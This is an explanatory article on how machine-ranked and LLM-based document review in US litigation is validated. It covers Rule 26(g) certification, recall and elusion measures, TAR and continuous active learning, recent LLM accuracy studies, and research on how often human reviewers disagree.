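# How machine-ranked document review is validated in litigation, and what that shows about certifying work no one fully reads

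## What document review is and what has to be certified

In document review, a party to a lawsuit goes through its own files and decides which it must give to its opponent. In the United States, this is part of discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure govern discovery in the federal trial courts. They have been in force since 1938 and, according to U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, were last amended in 2025.

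One side, the requesting party, serves written requests for documents, such as all communications between a company and a named regulator, or everything about the testing of a certain part. The other side, the producing party, searches its own email, shared drives and phones for documents that match, which lawyers call responsive. It must hand these over unless they are privileged, which mostly means they are confidential exchanges with a lawyer or a lawyer's own preparation for the case. Grossman and Cormack (2020) explain in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* that "document" now covers any unit of electronic information that a party might have to produce, including text messages and social media posts.

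The requesting party sees only the documents that the other side produces. When the producing party withholds documents as privileged, Rule 26(b)(5)(A) requires it to say so and to describe them well enough for the requesting party to contest the claim. It does not have to list the documents it judges non-responsive, and the requesting party has no routine way of learning what they contain.

In a large case, no one on the producing side has read most of the documents either. In an antitrust suit over the sweetener aspartame, the defendants gathered the equivalent of eighty million pages. In a much smaller matter, *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems*, handling 322,524 documents cost $791,700, or roughly $2.45 apiece. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, reports both cases. Three of its five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software, so they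 have a commercial interest in the subject. The article also cites a 2012 RAND survey that put review at about 73 percent of the cost of producing electronic documents. This expense gives every producing party a reason to read less. A common way to do that is technology-assisted review (TAR), in which software ranks or classifies documents so that people read only some of them. American courts have accepted TAR since 2012.

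### What the lawyer signs

Rule 26(g) requires a lawyer to sign every response to a discovery request. By signing, the lawyer certifies a belief, formed after "a reasonable inquiry," that the response is consistent with the rules and not unreasonable given the needs of the case. If the certification violates the rule without substantial justification, the judge must sanction the lawyer, the client or both, even without proof of bad faith.

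According to the committee note on the 1983 version of the rule, a lawyer who signs certifies a reasonable effort to make sure that the client has handed over every responsive document available to it. The signature does not certify that the client's factual answers are true. Whether the effort was reasonable is judged objectively, based on the circumstances, and the lawyer may rely on what the client says where appropriate. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Discharging Order to Show Cause Against Mr. Stephen L. Baity* quotes the note.

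The Colorado case shows how incomplete a production can be even after a reasonable inquiry. Tenants had sued a small-town housing authority over its rules on therapy pets. The authority's executive director searched the one office computer, and the defense lawyer or his paralegal spoke or wrote to her about discovery at least 25 times in the first half of 2017. Her searches yielded about 1,900 pages. The tenants' lawyers noticed that some of those pages referred to others they had never received. They then got missing emails from a state housing agency and, by subpoena, from the authority's outside consultant. After their forensic firm copied the computer's hard drive, they counted 258 pertinent documents, totaling 2,078 pages, that the authority had failed to disclose. The court still withdrew its threat to make the defense lawyer pay. It held that, given the timeline of the dispute, his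 conduct was not sanctionable. In such proceedings, a judge must avoid hindsight and resolve doubts in favor of the signer.

In two other cases, courts faulted lawyers for inadequately supervising their clients' searches. DLA Piper's *Rule 26(g) certification means more than guide and advise* (2020) describes a case in which a federal court in California sanctioned a lawyer for failing to oversee the client's search. EDRM's *Fed.R.Civ.P. 26(g) Was Violated by Permitting Client Searches With Minimal Oversight* describes another, in which the plaintiff complained that defense counsel had let their clients decide for themselves what was responsive, and the court found that this violated Rule 26(g).

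The second court also wrote that a signature on a discovery response certifies it as "complete and correct." This goes further than the text of Rule 26(g), which applies those words to disclosures, the basic information each side must provide at the outset without being asked. Responses must instead be consistent with the rules. The difference matters in a case with millions of files, because no lawyer could honestly certify that a production drawn from them was complete.

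### How proportionality limits the search

Rule 26(b)(1) sets the outer boundary of what a party can ask for. In the wording in force since December 2015, which EDRM's *Rule 26* reproduces, discovery reaches any nonprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defense "and proportional to the needs of the case." The rule then lists six considerations:

- the importance of the issues at stake;
- the amount in controversy;
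- the parties' relative access to the information;
- the parties' resources;
- the importance of the discovery in resolving the issues;
- whether its burden or expense outweighs its likely benefit.

The duty itself includes proportionality, so a producing party can invoke it without admitting a breach. A company defending a routine employment claim may reasonably stop searching at a point where the defendant in a billion-dollar patent case could not. A federal judge in New York expressed the general attitude in 2014, in a housing-finance case that Ahmadia and colleagues quote, when he said that no one "could or should expect perfection from this process."

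Neither rule sets a percentage of the responsive documents, such as 70 percent, that a lawyer must find for the search to be reasonable, and neither approves any particular software. *Technology-Assisted Review for Discovery Requests* (2017), a pocket guide for judges from the Federal Judicial Center, the federal judiciary's research body, therefore outlines factors for deciding whether and how a use of TAR may count as a reasonable inquiry.

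### The stages of a review

The work starts with collection. The producing party identifies the people likely to hold relevant material, whom lawyers call custodians, and copies their email and files along with any shared sources.

The party then culls the collection, discarding files that fall outside a date range, belong to minor custodians, or contain none of the agreed search terms. Grossman and Cormack (2018) write in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* that reading the whole collection is rare except in the smallest matters, and that culling makes the job affordable but loses a hard-to-establish number of responsive documents. Even after culling, non-responsive documents often outnumber responsive ones ten to one.

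People, software or a mixture of the two then review the remaining documents for responsiveness. Grossman and Cormack describe the aim of this stage as identifying, as nearly as practicable, "all and only" the documents that meet the requests. Lawyers then check the responsive documents for privilege. Cole (2026) explains in *Early Privilege Protocols* that amendments that took effect in December 2025 require the parties to discuss, at their first planning conference, how they will handle privilege claims. Finally, the producing party gives the responsive, nonprivileged documents to the other side, often in installments.

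Validation tests whether the whole review process, once finished, did what it was meant to do. This usually means drawing a random sample of documents and having a qualified person code them afresh. Ahmadia and colleagues distinguish validation from two activities that lawyers and judges often confuse with it. Quality assurance means designing the work to prevent errors, for example by training reviewers. Quality control means catching errors while the work is going on. A prudent producing party validates its review before declaring its production complete, while there is still time to search again.

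### Measuring what a review found

Suppose a collection holds 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 are responsive. A review marks 500 as responsive and sets the rest aside. Of those 500, 400 are actually responsive.

| | Actually responsive | Actually not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Set aside (the null set) | 600 | 98,900 | 99,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

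The basic measures all come from this table.

- **Prevalence**, which practitioners also call richness, is the share of the whole collection that is responsive: 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1 percent. It describes the files and says nothing about the quality of the review.
- **Recall** is the share of all responsive documents that the review found: 400 out of 1,000, or 40 percent.
- **Precision** is the share of the documents marked responsive that really are: 400 out of 500, or 80 percent.
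- The **null set** is the 99,500 documents set aside as non-responsive, most of which no person has read.
- **Elusion** is the share of the null set that is in fact responsive: 600 out of 99,500, or about 0.6 percent.

Researchers often combine recall and precision into one figure called F1, their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. Here F1 is 53 percent.

Accuracy, the measure most newcomers would choose, is the share of all documents that the review classified correctly. It is misleading when responsive documents are scarce, because the many easily classified irrelevant ones dominate the calculation. In this example the review correctly classified 400 responsive and 98,900 irrelevant documents, so its accuracy is 99.3 percent, yet it missed three-fifths of what the other side had asked for. A review that marked nothing as responsive would be 99 percent accurate. Bill Dimm's article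 on performance measures for e-discovery compares two algorithms with accuracies of 98.2 and 98.6 percent on the same task. The first required ten times as much document review as the second to reach 75 percent recall.

Elusion can mislead in the same way. The producing party in the example could truthfully tell a judge that more than 99 percent of what it withheld was irrelevant, even though it had failed to produce most of the relevant documents. Low elusion is especially misleading when relevant documents are scarce, but it can also mislead when they are more common. Ahmadia and colleagues describe a collection of a million documents, 10 percent of them responsive, in which the review marks 100,000 as responsive and is right about 55,000. Elusion is 5 percent and 91 percent of the classifications are correct, but recall is only 55 percent. Elusion and recall differ because elusion divides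 the missed documents by the size of the discard pile, while recall divides the responsive documents found by all the responsive documents in the collection.

A recall figure also depends on which documents are counted, so that is the first thing to check about any reported figure. Suppose that the 100,000 documents in the table were what remained after a search-term cull, and that the cull had removed another 1,000 responsive documents. The review's recall over the files it was given is still 40 percent, but its end-to-end recall, measured against everything the party collected, is 400 out of 2,000, or 20 percent. In their 2020 chapter, Grossman and Cormack treat these losses as compounding. If the search terms keep 85 percent of the responsive documents, the software finds 85 percent of those, and the human reviewers recognize 85 percent of what the software shows them, end-to-end recall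 is about 61 percent. In their 2018 chapter, they complained that validation too often covers only the review phase and ignores whatever the culling removed.

The table also differs from any real review in that every cell is filled in. In practice, the producing party knows the row totals, because it knows how many documents it marked and how many it set aside. It can check precision at modest cost by reading the documents it marked. But the 600 missed documents are scattered among the 99,500 it chose not to read, and unless it reads them all, it can only estimate how many it missed. Even the column headings are uncertain, since "actually responsive" in practice means that a careful person judged the document responsive, and careful people disagree.

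A lawyer's impression of how well a search went is a poor substitute for an estimate. In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron published an experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched the files on a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75 percent of the relevant documents. They had found about 20 percent, as Grossman and Cormack recount. Precision, the share of retrieved documents that were relevant, was 79 percent, which may be why the searchers thought they had done so well. A requesting party skimming the production would have formed the same impression.

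Rule 26(g) requires a belief formed after a reasonable inquiry, but those searchers' sincere belief was wrong by more than fifty percentage points. The problem is therefore how one side can responsibly certify a result that nobody has read in full, and what evidence should be enough for an opponent who has seen only the production, and a judge who has seen even less, to accept it.

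## How the review methods work and what each leaves unread

Which documents go unread, and why, depends on the review method. Four methods are common, and parties to large cases often combine them.

### Search terms followed by human reading

The lawyers draw up a list of words and phrases, often after bargaining with the other side, and software retrieves every document that contains any of them. Reviewers, often junior lawyers on contract, then read the retrieved documents one by one, following a written protocol that explains what counts as responsive. Such a protocol can run to dozens of pages, according to *Beyond the Bar*, a 2024 study from Relativity. A senior reviewer rereads some of each person's work, commonly 5 to 15 percent, as Ahmadia and colleagues report.

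Nobody reads a document that contains none of the search terms, so the choice of terms caps recall. In a 2014 paper, *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, Cormack and Grossman measured search terms from four real legal matters in which the requesting party had written or negotiated the list. In one matter, 98 terms retrieved 99 percent of the responsive documents, but only 2 percent of what they retrieved was responsive. In another, 46 terms retrieved 26 percent of the responsive documents, so about three-quarters would have gone unread if the parties had relied on that list alone. Even these recall figures may be too high, because Cormack and Grossman could count as responsive only what the original review had found and produced.

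### Early TAR

In the 2010s, commercial TAR products began to replace the word list with examples. Practitioners call the early approach TAR 1.0 or simple learning. Grossman and Cormack (2016), in *Continuous Active Learning for TAR*, set out the steps of its most elaborate version, which run roughly as follows:

1. The lawyers draw documents at random, code them and keep them out of the training. This control set serves to test the software's predictions. They go on drawing until it holds enough responsive documents, for example 70, which takes about 7,000 documents if 1 percent of the collection is responsive.
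2. They code a separate seed set, chosen at random or by any other means, and the software builds a model from it.
3. The software suggests more documents to code, typically borderline ones, and rebuilds the model with the new decisions.
4. When its predictions for the control set stop improving, training ends. Specialists call this point stabilization.
5. The software ranks the whole collection once. The lawyers pick a cutoff, and people read the documents above it.

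No one reads the documents below the cutoff, apart from the few that landed in the control or training sets.

The request is not used in the ranking. The software in Cormack and Grossman's 2014 experiments took the first 30,000 characters of each document, including the names of the sender and recipients, split them into overlapping four-character fragments, and recorded which fragments were present using about a million possible markers. The algorithm treated each document as a point in space and calculated the boundary that best separated the responsive examples from the rest. A document's score depended on which side of the boundary it was on and how far it was from the boundary.

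The ranking therefore depends heavily on the training examples, and a random sample can miss every relevant document of one type. Cormack and Grossman imagine a collection of 1,000,000 emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, in which 1 percent of each kind is relevant. A random training set of 1,100 documents would contain about 1,000 emails, ten of them relevant, and about 100 spreadsheets. There is a more than one-in-three chance that none of those spreadsheets is relevant. The software could then learn to rank all spreadsheets low, leaving the 1,000 relevant ones below the cutoff.

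### Continuous active learning

Continuous active learning (CAL), which practitioners also call TAR 2.0, has no separate training stage. The reviewer starts from a relevant document or a short query. The software ranks the collection and offers the documents most likely to be relevant, the reviewer codes them, and the software updates the ranking using those decisions. This repeats until few or none of the offered documents are relevant. In *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, Cormack and Grossman (2015) removed the settings that an operator had to adjust for each collection, leaving only the starting point and the coding as human input.

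In their 2016 article, Grossman and Cormack demonstrate the loop on 290,099 emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida. The task is to find every message about Apple Inc. The query "apple" finds an email about Apple executives' addresses and another from a person named Jo A Apple. After the reviewer accepts the first and rejects the second, "Steve Jobs" might raise a document's ranking and "Mrs. Apple" might lower it. Later, the word "TechNet" raises the ranking of a message about state broadband, and the reviewer corrects the error by rejecting the message.

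After a reviewer has marked 70 documents relevant and 38 irrelevant, the software shows a message about technology spending in schools that never mentions Apple. If the reviewer marks it relevant, the software shows more messages about school technology; otherwise, it ranks them lower. The reviewer's decisions on borderline documents therefore influence which documents anyone reads.

The documents that no one reads are those still low in the ranking when the party stops reviewing, and deciding when to stop is itself difficult. A responsive document unlike anything the reviewer has accepted can stay low throughout, which is why some products mix random documents into the queue. CAL can also lose a document that someone has read. When a reviewer wrongly rejects a document, it drops out of the production and the mistake becomes training data, as Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR*, a 2026 commentary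 for the trade publication Legal IT Insider.

### The 2014 comparison of training protocols

Some proponents of early TAR insisted that training documents had to be a random sample, for fear that any other choice would bias the software. Cormack and Grossman put this to the test in their 2014 paper. They simulated three protocols with the same learning algorithm:

- **Simple passive learning** trained on random documents, then ranked once.
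- **Simple active learning** started from documents found by a keyword search, then trained on those about which the algorithm was least certain, and ranked once.
- **CAL** started from the same keyword results and always took the highest-ranked documents next.

The eight review tasks came from the TREC 2009 Legal Track, a public research exercise, and from four actual legal matters. Whenever a protocol needed a coding decision, the program looked up the one recorded in an earlier review of the same files, mistakes included, so no one read the documents again. A separate and more careful set of judgments served as the answer key. Each protocol ran in batches of 1,000 documents.

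Cormack and Grossman then counted how many documents the simulated reviewer had to read, including those used for training, to find 75 percent of the responsive ones. The last three columns give that number in thousands.

| Task | Documents in collection | Responsive | CAL | Simple active learning, best case | Random training, best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 723,537 | 0.34% | 6 | 7 | 56 |
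| 202 | 723,537 | 1.31% | 11 | 12 | 26 |
| 203 | 723,537 | 0.25% | 6 | 6 | 99 |
| 207 | 723,537 | 1.22% | 11 | 13 | 35 |
| A | 1,118,116 | 0.36% | 11 | 12 | 85 |
| B | 409,277 | 1.52% | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 293,549 | 0.48% | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 405,796 | 3.92% | 18 | 18 | 37 |

Random training needed the most documents in every task, by a factor of less than two in task C and more than sixteen in task 203. Simple active learning comes close to CAL only because "best case" means that Cormack and Grossman used the answer key to pick the ideal moment to stop training, which a real team has to guess. In task 201, simple active learning needed 7,000 documents if training stopped at the ideal point and 237,000 if it stopped after the first 2,000.

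CAL could also perform poorly when it started from 1,000 random documents instead of keyword results. Task 203 then required reviewing 637,000 documents, most of the collection, because only two of the 1,000 were responsive.

There are reasons to be cautious about the size of CAL's lead. Cormack and Grossman compared a protocol that Cormack had helped devise with their own versions of its rivals. Their simulated reviewer, unlike human reviewers, always coded a given document the same way. No collection was more than 4 percent responsive, and Cormack and Grossman expected the lead to shrink in collections with a higher share of responsive documents. Their 75 percent figure also counts responsive documents shown to the reviewer, even if the reviewer did not recognize them as responsive. They later called this measure system recall, as distinct from user recall, which counts only the responsive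 documents that the reviewer also accepts.

Later tests also favored CAL. In *Evaluating Sentence-Level Relevance Feedback for High-Recall Information Retrieval*, Zhang, Cormack, Grossman and a colleague (2018) report that no method entered in a public evaluation in 2015 and 2016 beat its CAL baseline overall. But the CAL label alone guarantees little about a tool's performance. In *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (2024), an experiment with barristers reviewing documents in a live lawsuit, a provider's tool did worse than Cormack and Grossman's CAL on every measure. The paper's explanation is that the algorithm used in a continuous review can matter a great deal.

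### LLM review

In LLM review, a lawyer describes in ordinary language what counts as responsive, in about as much detail as human reviewers would get. The software applies these instructions to each document separately and returns a decision, a stated reason and usually a citation to the passage it relied on. Ahmadia and colleagues divide the work into three phases. The lawyers first try the instructions on a small, varied set of documents, examine the disagreements and revise the instructions. They then test the revised instructions on a random sample. Finally, they run them on the whole collection.

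EDRM's *Case Study* (2025), by Tara Emory, shows the first phase in practice. A subject-matter expert chose 10 to 15 example documents for each issue in the case, and the team went through four rounds of instructions. The team did no formal validation because the goal was to organize documents, not to certify a production. The instructions worked well for issues that required reading the content. They worked less well for rules with several conditions, such as requiring a document to mention a certain company and discuss a certain topic, and for anything that depended on dates.

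With this method, people may read only the trial documents, the random sample and perhaps the documents that the software marks responsive. The software processes every document, but no person looks at the ones it rejects. One attraction is that a responsive document does not have to resemble a training example. A vendor's representative quoted by Conventus Law said that even a single responsive document in a million would be marked on its content, but that describes how the software is designed to work, not a measured result.

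Cost can also lead a legal team to rank documents before using an LLM. HaystackID's *Leveraging Hybrid Generative AI +Technology-Assisted Review Workflows to Reduce Review Populations* describes a project with nearly 900,000 documents in which conventional TAR came first, which cut the LLM's share of the work by more than 90 percent. The ranking alone therefore determined how most of the collection was classified.

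The result depends largely on the wording of the instructions, the version of the model and the treatment of doubtful documents. The same instructions can also produce slightly different decisions from one run to the next, although Ahmadia and colleagues, most of whom work for Relativity, write that well-configured systems are more consistent than human teams.

### How accurate LLM review has been

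*Beyond the Bar*, which tested OpenAI's GPT-4 models in a live matter, reported recall of 96 percent, compared with about 55 percent for human reviewers. HaystackID claims 95.58 percent recall and 90 percent precision for its hybrid project. Companies that sell the service produced both sets of figures, and they can choose which projects to write up.

One 2026 study has had outside scrutiny. In June, the law firm Redgrave LLP published a comparison of Relativity's LLM tool, aiR for Review, with a 24-person team using Relativity's older active-learning software. Both reviewed 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid-industry files. The demanding review standard required a document to show compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard of federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. In *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026), Cimplifi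 describes its part in the project as neutral. Redgrave's co-managing partner, Robert Keeling, summarized the findings in *Results Are In*, published on Relativity's website.

An expert coded a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing how the software had coded them, and found 73 responsive. The LLM had found 64 of these, a recall of 88 percent, and the human team's process had found 47, a recall of 64 percent. The LLM's precision was lower, at 29 percent compared with 39 percent for the team. Because only 73 documents were responsive, the 95 percent confidence intervals for recall were wide, at 78 to 94 percent for the LLM and 52 to 75 percent for the team. The LLM process took about 18 hours of lawyers' time, and the team's took about 1,123.

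In October, Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalyzed the data, which Redgrave had given them. They objected that the two recall figures measured different things. In the team's process, a document counted as found only if the older software had selected it and a junior lawyer had then marked it responsive. In the LLM process, the software's flag was enough. Measured alike, the two tools look like this:

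| Recall | Software's selection alone | After junior lawyers' coding |
|---|---|---|
| LLM tool | 88% | 59.5% |
| Older active-learning tool | 97% | 64% |

The LLM's advantage disappears in both columns. The 97 percent is unremarkable, since the older tool had sent reviewers 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection, and Cormack and Grossman accept that using its selection unfiltered would probably be disproportionate. But the figure does show that most of the misses occurred in human review. The team's process missed 26 responsive documents in the sample, and the software had sent about 24 of them to reviewers, who rejected them.

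Cormack and Grossman also ran a version of CAL that learns from a fixed number of documents. Trained on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' decisions, it roughly matched the LLM. After the text had been converted to numbers, training and ranking took eight seconds on ordinary hardware. They conclude that LLM review was comparable to the established methods in this case, but not better.

The LLM looks better on one of their own figures, which measures how far each process agreed with the expert. They divided the number of documents that both the process and the expert marked responsive by the number that either did. On its stricter setting, the LLM scored 0.42, compared with 0.36 for their own method and 0.32 for the junior lawyers.

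The LLM saves time, but the 18 hours do not include anyone reading the documents it flagged. Judging by the sample, there were about 10,000 of these, and reading them at the human team's pace would take roughly another 250 to 330 hours. A party could avoid this work by producing the flagged documents unread, but about seven in ten of them would be non-responsive.

Both sides in this exchange had a stake in it. Redgrave's summary serves as marketing for Relativity, and Cormack and Grossman were defending methods they had developed. The evidence also comes from a single matter, with one review team and one set of instructions, which Redgrave keeps confidential. Cormack and Grossman add that results from the opioid litigation may not carry over to an obscure commercial dispute, because the opioid litigation was so widely reported. The evidence so far supports treating LLM review as a serious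 alternative to a conventional managed review, but not assuming 88 percent recall, or any other figure, in the next case.

### What LLM review changes for validation

A party can estimate recall from a random sample whatever software it has used. What changes is the work around that sample.

When TAR was new, requesting parties demanded a role in training the software, or at least access to the training documents, including the irrelevant ones. Producing parties resisted. LLM review may have no training set, in which case the opponent can ask to examine the instructions instead. But an opponent who reads the instructions still cannot tell how well they will work on files that neither side has read.

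The lack of a fine-grained ranking matters more. With CAL, a party that finds its recall too low can read further down the list, and the rate at which responsive documents turn up shows how much the extra reading yields. LLM tools tend to sort documents into a few grades. Everlaw's *Am Law 100 Firm Slashed Doc Review Time by Two-Thirds With GenAI* describes a tool whose four grades are Yes, Soft Yes, Soft No and No. In the Redgrave data, Cormack and Grossman found only two usable cut points. The strict one included only documents graded responsive or highly responsive. The liberal one, which produced the 88 percent, also included marginal documents and those on which the software had returned an error. They saw no principled way to choose between them. If even the liberal setting finds too little, the party can read some of the rejected documents without a ranking to guide it, switch to another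 method, or rewrite the instructions and run them again.

Once lawyers revise the instructions to fix errors in a sample, that sample can no longer reliably measure how well the instructions work. Suppose a trial sample contains 20 responsive documents and the first instructions catch 14. The lawyers study the six misses, add a sentence to deal with each, and the next run catches 19. Recall on the sample has risen from 70 to 95 percent, but it may have risen much less across the rest of the collection, because the new sentences were written to fit those six documents. Early TAR had the same problem when lawyers consulted the control set during training, since that set could no longer give an unbiased final score. The mistake is easier to make with an LLM because rewriting the instructions takes minutes.

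eDiscovery Today's *Effectively Organizing Documents with GenAI* (2025) describes how Emory's team used three sets of documents to guard against instructions that merely fit the examples. The team used the first set to teach the concept and the second to check whether the instructions had captured it. The third indicated how the instructions would perform in practice. The team still reported raw counts rather than recall, because small, hand-picked sets cannot support an estimate for a whole collection.

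For a production, Ahmadia and colleagues want a random sample that was not used in the tuning. They also cite advice that whoever writes the instructions should not have coded the control set or know what is in it. They suggest a sample of about 1,000 documents if responsive ones are common enough. A sample that size yielded 73 responsive documents in the Redgrave collection, where about 7 percent of documents were responsive, but it would yield only about ten if the rate were 1 percent.

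With an LLM, a party can run this test before the full review and discover bad instructions before paying to apply them to a million files. The result holds only for those instructions, that version of the model and that collection. If any of them changes, the party may have to test again. Ahmadia and colleagues also recommend taking another sample at the end in most cases.

The LLM's stated reasons help lawyers spot a misreading, but they raise a difficulty that a bare score does not. Ahmadia and colleagues warn that an explanation may not reflect how the model made its call and can make reviewers too trusting. After Redgrave's expert had finished coding, the firm showed him the LLM's reasons for flagging 151 documents that he had marked non-responsive. He changed ten to responsive. Keeling presents these as documents the expert had missed. On that reading, Cameron calculates, the expert's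 blind coding missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12 percent.

Cameron doubts that the reading is safe. No second expert judged whether the reasons were right or only persuasive, and nobody tested the reverse by showing him arguments against the documents he had accepted. Ahmadia and colleagues propose that the person coding a validation sample finish all of it before seeing the software's calls, then log any answers they change after seeing them.

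## How accurate human reviewers are

Lawyers long assumed that having a person read every document was the safest way to tell which ones were responsive. In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) quote a warning from the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, that this faith in manual review looked like "a myth." Research on how well people search for documents and how consistently they judge them supports the warning.

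### What searchers find and what they think they found

The best-known experiment tested searching rather than reading. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied lawyers using STAIRS, an IBM program that retrieved documents by the words in them. The collection held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. The searchers found about 20 percent of the relevant documents but believed they had found at least 75 percent. According to Blair (1996), in *STAIRS Redux*, the documents came from a lawsuit in which the City of San Francisco was suing the contractors who built the BART rail system over cost overruns, missed deadlines and poor performance. The claim was for $237 million. Writers often describe the lawsuit more narrowly, as one about a train accident.

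The two principal defense lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into queries. They could consult each other and revise the queries as often as they wanted. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied.

Blair and Maron then randomly sampled the parts of the unretrieved files where they expected to find relevant material. The lawyers coded these samples without knowing that their searches had missed the documents. Recall on the 40 requests that Blair and Maron measured ranged from 2.8 to 78.7 percent. These figures are maximums, because any relevant documents in the unsampled parts of the files would lower them.

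The searchers had failed to guess the words the documents used. People who were critical of the accident called it an accident, while those who might be to blame wrote of an "unfortunate situation" or "the subject of your last letter." Blair and Maron followed one technical term, "trap correction," through the files and found the same thing under the names "wire warp," "shunt correction system," "Roman circle method" and "air truck." After more than 40 hours of searching, they ran out of time before they had found all the synonyms. When a lawyer redid five of the paralegals' searches, average recall was 15 percent, compared with 11 percent for the paralegals, and the difference was not statistically significant.

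Gerard Salton, a leading researcher on text retrieval, objected that the searchers could have found more by accepting more irrelevant documents, and that such low recall was typical of working systems. Neither objection explains why the searchers thought they had found more than they had.

The experiment does not show how well people judge the documents they read. Blair and Maron did find that the lawyers' answers were almost perfectly consistent when they were given some of the same documents several times in a blind test. But these two lawyers knew the case thoroughly and were judging documents against their own requests, and larger tests gave much worse results.

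### How far experts agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between reviewers by overlap, also called the Jaccard index, which is the number of documents both reviewers marked relevant divided by the number that at least one did. Cormack and Grossman used it on the Redgrave data. If one reviewer marks four documents and another marks three, and two are the same, the overlap is two out of five, or 40 percent. Unlike accuracy, overlap ignores the documents that both reviewers rejected.

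*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) compared three sets of judgments on 49 search topics from TREC, the series of retrieval experiments run by the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The assessors were professionals, most of them former intelligence analysts. For each topic, the person who had written it judged a set of documents, and two others judged the same documents independently. The overlap between pairs of assessors was 42, 43 and 49 percent. Measured against the topic writer's judgments, one of the other assessors had 53 percent recall and 81 percent precision, and the other had 62 percent recall and 82 percent precision.

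Voorhees found that such disagreement did not ruin comparisons between search systems. The systems came out in nearly the same order whichever assessor's judgments she used. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues repeated the test in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025), using short passages and brief queries with no explanation of what the searcher wanted. Overlap fell to 15 percent, but the order of the systems again stayed much the same.

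That result is much more reassuring for researchers than for courts. A researcher can compare two systems and ignore the absolute scores, which a set of NIST slides calls "not meaningful" for this purpose. A judge usually has one review and one recall figure, with nothing to compare it to.

Lawyers argued that these findings did not apply to them, because a request for production is more precise than a typical search topic and lawyers are better than laypeople at judging what falls within it. Researchers were able to check this using data from a real production.

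### Three reviews of the same Verizon documents

When Verizon bought the telephone company MCI, the U.S. Justice Department demanded documents for its antitrust review. Verizon had 225 lawyers review 1.6 million items, working 16 hours a day, seven days a week, for about four months, at a cost of $13.6 million. About two years later, Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, took a random sample of 5,000 documents from this review. Two teams of five experienced reviewers, A and B, each coded the whole sample without being told the original decisions.

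The original lawyers had marked 488 of the 5,000 documents responsive. Team A marked 1,209 and Team B marked 1,438. The two teams had only 580 in common, which is 28 percent of the documents that either team marked. By the same measure, each team's overlap with the original review was about 16 percent.

The teams gave the same answer on 70 percent of the documents. But two teams marking documents responsive at random, at the same rates as these teams, would have agreed on about 61 percent, because most documents are non-responsive.

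Oot, a senior Verizon litigator and co-author of the study, then reviewed the 1,487 documents on which the teams disagreed and judged only about a quarter of them responsive. Adding these to the 580 that both teams had marked responsive gives an adjudicated standard of 955 responsive documents. Reviews of the sample can therefore be scored against either the original production or the adjudicated standard, with very different results.

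| Review being scored | Recall, original production as key | Precision, original production as key | Recall, adjudicated key | Precision, adjudicated key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 49% | 20% | 77% | 61% |
| Team B | 54% | 18% | 84% | 56% |
| Original review | | | 23% | 44% |

Team B's decisions are the same in both halves of the table, but its recall rises by 30 points and its precision triples from one half to the other. The bottom row shows that a $13.6 million review by 225 lawyers found less than a quarter of the responsive documents, measured against the adjudicated key.

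The adjudicated key behind that last figure favors Teams A and B, because whatever they agreed on counted as correct without further checking. Oot therefore had no chance to side with the original lawyers on the 139 documents they had marked responsive and both teams had rejected. Still, the original production is hardly a better key, since it came from hundreds of tired people, few of whom knew much about the business issues.

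The choice of key also limits what the study can show about machines. Roitblat and colleagues had two commercial systems classify the whole collection and scored them against the original production. The systems matched the human teams on recall, at 46 and 53 percent, and had higher precision, at 27 and 29 percent. Roitblat and colleagues concluded that software was no less accurate than a team of reviewers. Grossman and Cormack point out, however, that the precision advantage of about ten points is small compared with the effect of changing the key. Rescoring the systems against the adjudicated key would not have been fair either, because one of them had used the adjudicated decisions in its own work.

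Even an accurate checker can badly distort measured recall when responsive documents are rare. Suppose a collection has 100,000 documents, 1,000 of them responsive, and a review finds exactly those 1,000. The person checking the review recognizes 90 percent of responsive documents and wrongly marks 1 percent of the others as responsive. That person will mark 1,890 documents as responsive, 900 correctly and 990 by mistake. The review found only 900 of these, so its measured recall is 48 percent. Most of the shortfall comes from the 1 percent error rate, because it applies to 99,000 documents.

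### Mistakes or differences of opinion

Why reviewers disagree matters as well as how often. A careful second look can correct mistakes caused by inattention, but it can't settle how to classify a document on which reasonable lawyers would differ. If there are many such documents, recall has no exact value to estimate.

Barnett and Godjevac (2011), two e-discovery consultants, compared seven groups' reviews of the same documents. Any two groups agreed on 66 to 85 percent of the documents, and no group was clearly better than the rest. Some commentators took findings like these to mean that responsiveness is a matter of opinion and that no gold standard can exist. Senior lawyers who had judged relevance in a TREC exercise, quoted by Roitblat and colleagues, gave a reason to expect such disagreement. They said that how broadly they read a request depends on who is asking, the risk of producing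 the document and how willing the client is to face a challenge.

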